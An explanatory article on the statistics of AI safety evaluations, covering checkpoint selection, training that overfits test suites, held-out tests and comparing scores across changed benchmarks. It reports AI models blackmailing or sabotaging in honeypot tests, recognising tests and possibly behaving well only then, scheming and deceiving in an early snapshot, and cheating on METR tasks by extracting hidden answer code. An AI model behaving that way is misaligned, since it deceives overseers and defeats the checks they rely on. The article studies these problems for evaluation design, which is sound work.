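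She can also run more prompts. Suppose she runs four times as many on the new checkpoint, which halves the standard error to 1 point, and the measured rate is still 6%. With the prior that allows for jumps, the probability that the checkpoint is over the limit rises from 8% to 59%. With the prior that allows only small drift, it rises from 0.006% to 0.2%, so an evaluator who had ruled out a jump would still clear the checkpoint. A developer should therefore check whether a checkpoint passes on the new responses alone before relying on a pooled estimate to clear it. If it passes only when the earlier responses are included, the result depends on the assumption about drift.

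## Choosing a checkpoint, or changing the training, because of the results

Developers use test results to choose which checkpoint to keep and to decide how to train the next one. A Bayesian evaluator can account for how the checkpoint was chosen if her prior is good enough. Changing the training is a harder problem, because once a developer has trained a model to pass particular tests, passing them no longer provides the same evidence that the model is safe.

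### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints whose true rates of harmful responses average 6%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Evaluators test each checkpoint on about 140 prompts, so each measured rate has an independent error of roughly 2 percentage points. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate.

The measured rates vary because of real differences between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 points. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean, so the selected checkpoint's measured rate is on average 1.87 × 2.24 = 4.2 points better than the mean, or about 1.8%. But real differences account for only a fifth of the variance, so on average only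 a fifth of that advantage, or 0.8 points, is real. The selected checkpoint's expected true rate is therefore about 5.2%, above the 5% limit. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

A Bayesian evaluator whose prior matches the true distribution (mean 6%, standard deviation 1 point) needs no extra correction. Partial pooling turns a measurement of 1.8% into an estimate of 5.2%, with a 57% probability that the checkpoint is over the limit. She would report the same figures if she had picked this checkpoint before the test. She has all 20 measurements and can already see which is lowest, so learning that the developer chose that one gives her no new information.

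With a flat prior, she would estimate the rate at 1.8% and the probability that it is over the limit at 5.5%. Her 95% interval would extend 3.9 points either side of the measurement. Such an interval contains the true rate 95% of the time for a checkpoint picked at random, but only about two-thirds of the time for the winning checkpoint.

The statistician Philip Dawid examined this puzzle in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes. Most people feel that an analyst who picks her question after seeing the data should adjust for that, but Bayes' theorem requires no adjustment. Dawid attributed the conflict to the prior, arguing that convenient standard priors for problems with many unknowns can carry unreasonable assumptions. Under the flat prior in this example, enormous differences between checkpoints are as plausible as small ones, so the evaluator accepts the winning checkpoint's whole lead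 as real.

As with drift between checkpoints, the estimate depends on a spread that the data can't pin down. If the true standard deviation were 2 points instead of 1, the same measurement of 1.8% would imply a rate of 3.9%. (If the developer reports only the winner, an outsider can't estimate the spread at all.)

It is easier to test the winner again on new prompts, since its luck on the old ones won't carry over. Rerunning the old prompts would remove only part of the luck, since the winner may have done well partly because those 140 prompts happened to suit it, and they would suit it again.

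### How much of the lead survives on new items

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found that the same thing happens with real checkpoints. They studied 75 runs that fine-tuned language models (trained them further on examples) to answer maths or common-sense questions. Each run produced between 10 and 31 checkpoints. For each run, they randomly split the test items in half 200 times. Each time, they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves.

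The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34). Chang and colleagues call the difference between these two gains same-item optimism. It made up about 96% of the apparent gain, compared with 80% in the example of 20 checkpoints.

They also tried choosing checkpoints with a separate set of validation items. In 60 of the maths runs, using about 300 items instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on independent test items by 0.32 points, but it was only 0.01 points ahead of the final checkpoint (−0.33 to 0.35). They repeated the experiment on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, fixing the method before training began. Using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.87 points, but it still led the final checkpoint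 by only 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22). More validation data led to better choices, but neither experiment showed that choosing a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

A developer could easily miss this by comparing its selection rule with a poor alternative. Many developers keep the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in the validation data. In the 60 maths runs, that rule did 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy did 0.71 points better than that rule, but only about 0.01 points better than keeping the final checkpoint.

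Chang and colleagues used fairly small training runs and measured accuracy, not harm. But same-item optimism requires only noisy measurements and a choice based on them, so safety evaluators should expect it too. Its size will depend on how much their checkpoints really differ.

### Evaluating the procedure instead of the winner

Developers also choose between prompts and programs that they build around a model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which candidate scored best on the items used and how well the whole procedure of searching and then deploying the result would do on new tasks. The scores show which candidate did best on those items, but the winner's score tends to overestimate how well the procedure would do on new tasks.

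Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished. The evaluators fix a shortlist of candidates and take a pool of test items that the search didn't use. They split the pool into two parts, use the scores on one part to give each candidate a weight, and calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other part. They repeat this over several splits and average the results. To get a confidence interval, they randomly reweight the test items many times, without running the search again. The interval accounts for each item's effect on both the candidates' weights and the final scores.

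Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN in simulations and in experiments with eleven openly available models on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on many subjects. Reporting the winner's score could overstate performance enough to change the conclusion about whether a tuned system was better than the default one. SIREN's estimates stayed close to the quantity they are meant to measure.

SIREN's weighted average may not be the quantity a developer wants. In the paper's main experiments, each candidate's weight was proportional to exp(score/τ), with scores between 0 and 1 and τ set to 1. If two checkpoints gave harmless responses 98% and 94% of the time, the first would get a weight of 51% and the second 49%, so SIREN would estimate something close to their simple average. If τ were 0.01, the first would get 98%, which is much closer to always releasing the best checkpoint. The proofs cover smooth weights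 like these, but they need an extra condition to cover always picking the top scorer.

SIREN also doesn't estimate the rate of any particular checkpoint. It suits a developer who wants to know whether its method of choosing checkpoints works. If the developer is deciding whether to release checkpoint 14, the evaluators should test it on new prompts.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Developers can overfit a test without seeing any of its questions if they see enough scores. For example, a developer could submit 101 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then reverse all the answers in each set that scores below 50%. If the developer then answers each question with the majority answer from the 101 sets, the combined answers will score about 60% on this test and about 50% on new questions.

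Two proposals from 2015 started much of the research on preventing this. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, lets analysts study one dataset freely but query a second only through an algorithm. When an analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, the algorithm compares the answers from the two datasets. If they roughly agree, it returns the first dataset's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the second. If they disagree, it returns the second dataset's answer with random noise added, and counts this against a fixed limit. Analysts can therefore ask a huge number of questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

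Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder, a leaderboard method for machine-learning competitions. It shows a competitor a new score only if that score beats their previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a suitable margin, the coin-tossing strategy fails because nearly every submission gets the same score back.

Both methods work by limiting what people learn from the hidden items. But safety evaluators often show developers exactly which prompts caused a failure, because developers want that information to fix it.

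### When training responds to the tests

In the example of 20 checkpoints, choosing one didn't change its true rate. Now suppose a developer finds that a checkpoint gives harmful responses 8% of the time, both on the suite and in general use. The developer studies the failures, adds training data to correct them, and produces a new checkpoint that gives harmful responses to 1% of the suite's prompts. The model may have become safer in general, or it may have improved only on these prompts and very similar ones.

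A simple model has one term for each possibility. Let the log-odds of a harmful response be

g + s for a prompt in the suite, and g for a new prompt.

Here g describes the model's general behaviour and s describes its fit to the suite. A negative s means the model looks safer on the suite than it is.

Results from the suite depend only on the sum g + s. If 1% of responses are harmful, the sum is about −4.6, and the evaluators can measure it as precisely as they like by running the suite again. But they cannot tell from the suite alone how much of the sum is g and how much is s. The stopping rule still cancels out of the posterior, but the likelihood θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ now describes the rate on the suite, not the rate in general use.

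The rest of the inference therefore depends on the prior. Retraining has lowered the log-odds on the suite by 2.15. Suppose the evaluator's priors for the change in g and for s were both normal distributions centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the change in g and one she isn't sure of for s. The table shows what she should conclude if she has run the suite so many times that sampling error is negligible.

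| Standard deviation of suite fit | Estimated rate on new prompts | Probability that this rate is over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no suite fit) | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 21% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 53% |

Even these figures may be too favourable, because they treat s as equally likely to be positive or negative, and training aimed at the suite should make it negative. If the evaluator expects s to be around −1, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate becomes 4.7% and the probability 46%.

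New prompts resolve the problem because their results depend on g alone. In the row with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of being over the limit is 21%, and ten thousand more responses to the old prompts would leave it there. With 200 new prompts, the probability would fall below 1% if 4 responses were harmful and rise to about a third if 10 were.

### Evidence from Anthropic's training experiments

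Anthropic has seen suite fit in its own models. In one type of test, called a honeypot, a Claude model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, and has an opportunity to reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

The team first generated similar honeypots and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant not misbehaving in them. The rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. But training on scenarios like those in the suite did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that the team had held out. An evaluator who looked only at the suite would have missed this and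 concluded that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

They got better results from a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the improvement on the honeypots with 1/28 as much data, and the model trained on it also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. In the simple model, training on the advice data changed g, while much of the effect of the honeypot data was on s.

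Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the artificial honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the tests. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training data. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the models differ in many other ways.

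The test also became much less useful for these two models. In a passage quoted by the developer and blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic says it did not report full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model, like Sonnet 4.5, often showed in its output that it recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. It links the problem to the suite's design, which used many variants of three core scenarios. Training on similar scenarios may also have made them easier to recognise.

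Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a test makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's refusals. In that case the suite covers nearly all of the behaviour the developer wants to change, and s hardly matters.

### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The card soon led to an argument about whether a model's final test results mean much if the developer used the same tests throughout training.

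It appeared to one critic that Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints of the model, used the results to guide training, and stopped once the model passed enough of them. This procedure guarantees that the released checkpoint passes most of the tests. But a model could also pass because it recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, or because training had corrected its behaviour in those cases and few others. It might even be the first checkpoint to pass by luck. The critic doubted that Anthropic would have seen different results if the model had been deceptive.

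The critic also pointed to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. It never tested the version Anthropic released. The critic wanted outside evaluators to test the final checkpoint and Anthropic to keep some tests back until then.

Several Anthropic researchers who had worked on the card replied that the alignment assessment was not a safety case. The argument for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on its limited ability to cause a catastrophe rather than on its good behaviour. They added that most of the assessment came from people and software searching for bad behaviour rather than from a fixed set of prompts. When they found that the model would resort to blackmail, they avoided training on similar scenarios because they considered that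 too narrow a fix.

One of them conceded that an active search only postpones the problem, because a developer could keep retraining until its best search methods found nothing, and that result would again be hard to interpret. He didn't think Anthropic had done much of this with this model.

Another said the team's stopping rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If the team had used a lot of information from one test during training, it gave more weight to others, but it had not kept any test completely unused until the end. He also argued that testing early snapshots made hidden deception less likely, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during development.

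The suite-fit model supports relying on tests that influenced training less, since they should have a smaller s. But an outsider needs to know which tests those were and how much the team learned from each. If the same people see all the results, every test is likely to influence training a little.

The argument from early snapshots is harder to assess. Apollo's findings show that tests could catch bad behaviour at that stage. When later tests no longer find the behaviour, we can't tell from the earlier failures whether training removed it or made it harder to detect. That depends on what the developer did in between, and new kinds of test are the best way to find out.

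The argument from limited capability has since become harder to sustain. After the exchange, Anthropic spent six months on a report of about 60 pages on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4. According to the summary of Bowman's (2025) talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on evidence about how the models behave, and training on the tests weakens that evidence.

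### Held-back tests since Claude 4

Anthropic's later cards still rely on its own behavioural tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. Kutasov and colleagues used audits of this kind as held-out checks on training that targeted a different suite. If Anthropic chooses training data based on the audit results, the audit is no longer held out. It would still be harder to overfit than a fixed list of prompts, but a record score would be weaker evidence of alignment.

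Anthropic's assessments still attract similar criticism. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's reassurances go further than its evidence supports, citing doubts about the behavioural measures and the model's awareness of being tested. It doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

Google's advice to developers separates the two uses of testing more formally. Teams run development evaluations throughout training to measure progress. A group outside the development team usually runs assurance evaluations at the end of major milestones or training runs, using strictly managed datasets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a similar division for red-teaming. Specialists outside the model team carry it out and give that team only high-level findings. The model team can still respond to those findings, but it is less likely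 to train on the exact prompts that caused a failure.

### Rationing a held-out suite

When a model fails a held-out test, the developer will try to fix the model and run the test again, and the test then begins to guide the training. The developer can avoid this only by abandoning every model that fails, but it can limit how much it learns from each test run.

Suppose independent evaluators draw 200 prompts at random and keep them secret. The developer may submit up to five checkpoints in turn, and the evaluators tell it only whether each has passed. The first checkpoint can't depend on the secret prompts. The second depends on them only through the first one's failure, so the developer would have built the same model whichever prompts caused that failure. The same goes for the third, fourth and fifth. A checkpoint over the limit therefore has no better chance of passing than it would on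 new prompts. This means the chance of any false clearance is at most five times the chance for a single test.

In the running example, a checkpoint just over the limit gives at most 3 harmful responses out of 200 about 0.9% of the time. If the evaluators use 3 as the pass mark instead of 4, the chance of a false clearance over all five attempts is at most 4.5%, even if they use the same 200 prompts every time. However, a checkpoint with a true rate of 1% then fails 14% of the time instead of 5%.

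This protection disappears if the evaluators report the number of harmful responses. A failed test can then have 197 different results, from 4 harmful responses to 200. Four failures can produce about 1.5 billion different sequences of results, and the developer might build a different fifth model for each, so multiplying 0.9% by the number of possible models no longer gives a useful limit. If the evaluators also share the prompts and responses, the developer can train on them.

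A developer that needs those details to fix its model can have them if the evaluators then retire the prompts and draw 200 new ones for the next attempt. Five attempts would need 1,000 prompts. New prompts prevent suite fit, but the developer still gets five chances to pass by luck, so the evaluators should use a pass mark of 3 here too.

The new prompts also have to differ in substance from the old ones. If a suite contains 50 versions of the same blackmail scenario, holding back 10 of them won't reveal much suite fit, because training on the other 40 will also affect the model's behaviour on those 10. Chang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by keeping all versions of a maths question on the same side of the split. Safety evaluators should hold back whole families of scenarios, preferably including some that different people wrote using different methods.

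A sensible plan would let the developer use most tests freely during training. Evaluators would run a second set only at major milestones and reveal only whether the model passed. They would save a third set for the checkpoint the developer intends to release, with enough spare prompts for another attempt. They would record every use of the second and third sets and what they told the developer each time, because the pass mark depends on the number of attempts.

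Outside evaluators used to have difficulty keeping their prompts secret, because they had to send them to the developer unless the developer gave them the model's parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a double-blind arrangement that uses secure computing to hide the prompts from Google and the parameters from the evaluator. This prevents the developer from training on the prompts, but the developer can still submit one checkpoint after another until one passes, so the evaluator still has to count the attempts.

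## Comparing scores after the evaluation suite has changed

Drawing new prompts at random from the same pool does not change θ. But evaluators often make bigger changes, such as writing harder tasks when models begin to pass the old ones, correcting mistakes in the answer key or giving the model better tools. The same checkpoint can then get a different score.

The stopping-rule result assumes that one θ applies to every response, so it doesn't cover combined results from an old and a new suite. Suppose a checkpoint gives harmful responses to 5% of prompts in the original suite and 2% in an easier one. If the evaluators switch to the easier suite halfway through 58 prompts, the checkpoint has a 13% chance of giving no harmful responses, compared with 5.1% on the original suite alone. An evaluator who combines the two halves therefore can't report the usual 4.85% probability that the checkpoint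 is over the limit.

### Which changes alter the quantity measured

Adding prompts from the same pool, or sampling more responses to each prompt, makes a score more precise without changing what it estimates. Almost any other change to the suite can move the expected score.

New items may be harder or easier than the old ones, and removing faulty items also changes the mix of items. A new grader can change the score even if the responses stay the same. If 5% of a checkpoint's responses are harmful and the grader misses a fifth of them, the measured rate is 4%. A grader that caught them all would raise it to 5%, and a careless reader would think the model had become worse.

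The scoring rule determines what counts as a pass. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so one-attempt and best-of-five scores measure different things.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the test. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. It also sets the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model must answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens, and the session ends at 1,000,000. A larger budget would help most with problems that need long reasoning.

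A change that alters what the suite measures may still be an improvement. If the old prompts were a poor sample of real use and the new ones are a good sample, the developer should apply its 5% limit to the new ones. But it can't attribute the difference between an old score and a new one to a change in the model.

### Versions, reruns and anchor items

Evaluators should freeze and number each version of the suite before they change it. Each version should cover the tasks, graders, scoring rule, harness, token budget and analysis code. For example, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists two numbered versions of its results and links to the code and raw data.

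The next step is to run stored checkpoints on the new suite. This is the most reliable way to compare an old checkpoint with a new one, because both are tested on the same tasks under the same conditions. Outside evaluators can't always do this. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer publicly available, some needed large changes to the harness, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. A developer has its own checkpoints, so its main obstacle is cost.

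If several parts of the suite change together, evaluators should also test some checkpoints with only one of those parts changed. Otherwise they won't know which change affected the score.

Evaluators should also keep some anchor items, test items that appear unchanged in both versions. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, each round of the international school surveys TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) shares 60% of its items with the next. The 2007 and 2011 TIMSS eighth-grade mathematics tests had 126 items in common. METR left 102 tasks unchanged in its 2026 update, or 45% of the new suite.

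Evaluators can then use the anchors and reruns to put all the scores on one scale. This requires a statistical model of how capability and difficulty combine.

### The Rasch model

The simplest such model is the one-parameter item-response model, or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each checkpoint a capability c and each task a difficulty d. The probability that the checkpoint passes the task is

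P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c − d)).

The log-odds of passing are therefore c − d, measured in units called logits. A checkpoint passes 50% of the tasks whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% of those 1 logit easier and 27% of those 1 logit harder.

If checkpoints A and B attempt the same task, their log-odds of passing differ by c_B − c_A. The task's difficulty cancels out, so easy and hard tasks should give the same difference. A set of anchors can therefore link two suites even if the anchors are easier than the other tasks. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, gives this "test-free measurement" as one reason for the model's special status. Another is that a checkpoint's total number of passes on a given set of tasks contains all the information those results provide about its capability, so it doesn't matter which tasks it passed.

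The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators have to choose it, e.g. by setting the average difficulty of the old tasks to 0. If two suites have no tasks and no checkpoints in common, each has its own zero, and evaluators can't put them on a common scale from the scores alone.

### When 30% beats 40%

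Suppose checkpoint A passes 40 of 100 old tasks and checkpoint B passes 30 of 100 new ones. The new tasks are 1 logit harder, and for simplicity all the tasks within a suite are equally difficult. With the old difficulty set to 0, the two capabilities are

c_A = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41

c_B = 1 + ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 0.15.

B is more capable by 0.56 logits despite its lower score, and it would pass about 54% of the old tasks.

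To judge whether this lead could be due to chance, the evaluators need its standard error. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√[np(1 − p)], which is 0.20 for A and 0.22 for B. The standard error of the lead is √(0.20² + 0.22²), or 0.30. B therefore leads by 1.9 standard errors, and a Bayesian with a flat prior would be 97% sure that B is more capable.

But this calculation treats the shift of 1 logit as known. If the evaluators estimated the shift with a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of the lead rises to √(0.30² + 0.40²), or 0.50. The lead is then 1.1 standard errors, and the probability that B is more capable falls to 87%.

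Testing both checkpoints on ten times as many tasks would raise the figure only to 1.4, because it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the shift. Running A on the 100 new tasks would be better. The model predicts that A will pass about 20 of them. If it does, B leads 30 to 20 on the same tasks, a difference of 0.54 logits with a standard error of 0.33, or 1.6 standard errors. The evaluators would then no longer need to know how much harder the new tasks are.

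The result also depends on how much difficulty varies within each suite. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 logits in both suites, many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for either checkpoint, so making every task 1 logit harder changes the pass rate less. With the same scores of 40% and 30%, B is then ahead by only about 0.3 logits and would pass about 45% of the old tasks. Evaluators should therefore estimate the difficulty of individual tasks if they have enough data.

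### Carrying the linking error

Linking error is the uncertainty about how one version's scale relates to another's. With anchors, much of it comes from which items are chosen. In theory, every anchor should show the same difference between A and B, but B might be 2 logits better on one and no better on another. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 logits, nine anchors give a linking error of 1.2/√9, or 0.4 logits. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 36 anchors, and 0.1 takes 144.

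PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, adds this error to its published trends. Monseur and Berezner explain that the standard error of a PISA trend includes sampling error, measurement error and a third component for the choice of common items. TIMSS and PIRLS included only sampling and measurement error, which made their trends look more certain. Statisticians still disagree about the best method. PISA changed its method in 2015, and *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) compares the alternatives.

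Linking error affects only comparisons across versions, and all comparisons between the same two versions share the same error. If the evaluators overestimate the shift by 0.4 logits, every checkpoint tested on the new suite looks 0.4 logits too capable compared with those tested on the old suite, and testing more new checkpoints won't average the error away. Errors also build up over successive versions. After four updates, each with an independent linking error of 0.2, a comparison between the first version and the latest has an error of 0.4. Evaluators can avoid this buildup by linking each new version directly to the first one, for example by rerunning the same stored checkpoints every time.

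Uncertainty about the shift can change a safety decision. In the running example, suppose the evaluators write new prompts that raise the log-odds of a harmful response by 1. A checkpoint exactly at the 5% limit on the old prompts will then give harmful responses to 12.5% of the new ones. If the shift has a standard error of 0.4, the equivalent limit on the new prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. A checkpoint that scores 10% on the new prompts might therefore be well within the old limit or well over it.

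A Bayesian evaluator can treat the shift as another unknown in her model, with its own prior. Her posterior will then reflect the linking error. But as with suite fit, she can't learn the shift from the new checkpoint's results on the new suite alone.

### New tasks and a new analysis at METR

METR sums up a model's performance in software and research tasks as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's formula, as given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), resembles the Rasch model:

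log-odds of success = β(log h − log t).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that METR estimates separately for each model. Because METR measures difficulty in human time, it can add new tasks without relying on anchors, but the link between versions of the suite is then only as accurate as those times. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimated times fall within a factor of four of the true ones, and 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its current suite have only an estimated time.

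METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the change from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because tasks were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. The table gives its estimates for four models under both versions.

| Model | Time horizon, version 1.0 | Time horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
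| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's under the old version of METR's task suite and 59 times as long under the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one gives a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both versions. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted a slight change in what it was estimating because it considered the new suite better.

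Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals allow for the variation expected from a completely new set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should differ by less than that.

METR also switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, and tested that change separately by running five models on the old tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer with Inspect (164 minutes, compared with 122 with Vivaria), but the difference in its scores wasn't significant. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change. If the software helps some models and hinders others, evaluators can't correct for it by adding the same number to every score.

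In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had included a penalty on steep slopes that made the curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, although the models and tasks were the same.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which lengthened the estimate. METR also compared several formulas by how well they predicted tasks left out of the fit. The best one used the same slope for every model, which would be closer to the Rasch model.

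### Three scores for one model

For some models, the scoring rule matters more than any of this. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

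| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts was not neutral, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits.

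Applying the standard rule to every model defines the score consistently but may not compare skill fairly. A model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly loses more under this rule than a model that rarely cheats. No fixed adjustment converts a score under one rule into a score under the other, because the difference depends on how often each model cheats and on which tasks. Evaluators should report the cheating rate with the score and check whether their conclusion holds under each rule. In this case, METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities weren't far beyond the state of the art.

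### Correcting the answer key

Epoch AI had a second group of reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems and reported that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338.

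Errors of this kind lower every model's score and make good models look more alike. Suppose a third of the problems have a wrong answer key. Two models that would score 80% and 90% on a corrected set would score about 53% and 60%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. A developer whose policy depends on a particular score would still have to set the threshold again.

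If only the answer key has changed, evaluators can regrade stored responses, which costs almost nothing. If the wording of a problem has changed, they have to rerun the models. Epoch has kept the old version available and, according to Backlist, has rescored some earlier models. About 60% of the problems in the corrected set are unchanged and could serve as anchors.

### One model under two harnesses

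ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model has to work out the rules as it plays, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

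OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them.

The new harness helped Astra by different amounts at different reasoning efforts. Its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort. If we treat these scores as pass rates, which is only roughly right, the gain was 3.7 logits at maximum effort and 5.4 at low effort. An evaluator who estimated the shift at one setting and applied it at the other would be badly wrong.

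Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize wants a common, minimal harness for comparing companies' models, and now publishes both results with labels. A developer testing for a dangerous-capability threshold should use the stronger harness. But to find out how much training has added, it should run the old and new checkpoints under both harnesses. Otherwise it could mistake a better harness for a jump in the model's ability, or miss a real jump because the harness changed too.

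### An index that changes when new results arrive

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who extend the Rasch approach to whole benchmarks. They assume that the log-odds of model m's score on benchmark b are

α_b(C_m − D_b),

where C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty.

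Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so they left out any model with results on three or fewer. They also had to fix the scale's zero and unit. The data can't determine the unit when the slopes are free, because halving all the capabilities and difficulties and doubling the slopes gives an equally good fit. The paper sets the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1, while the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

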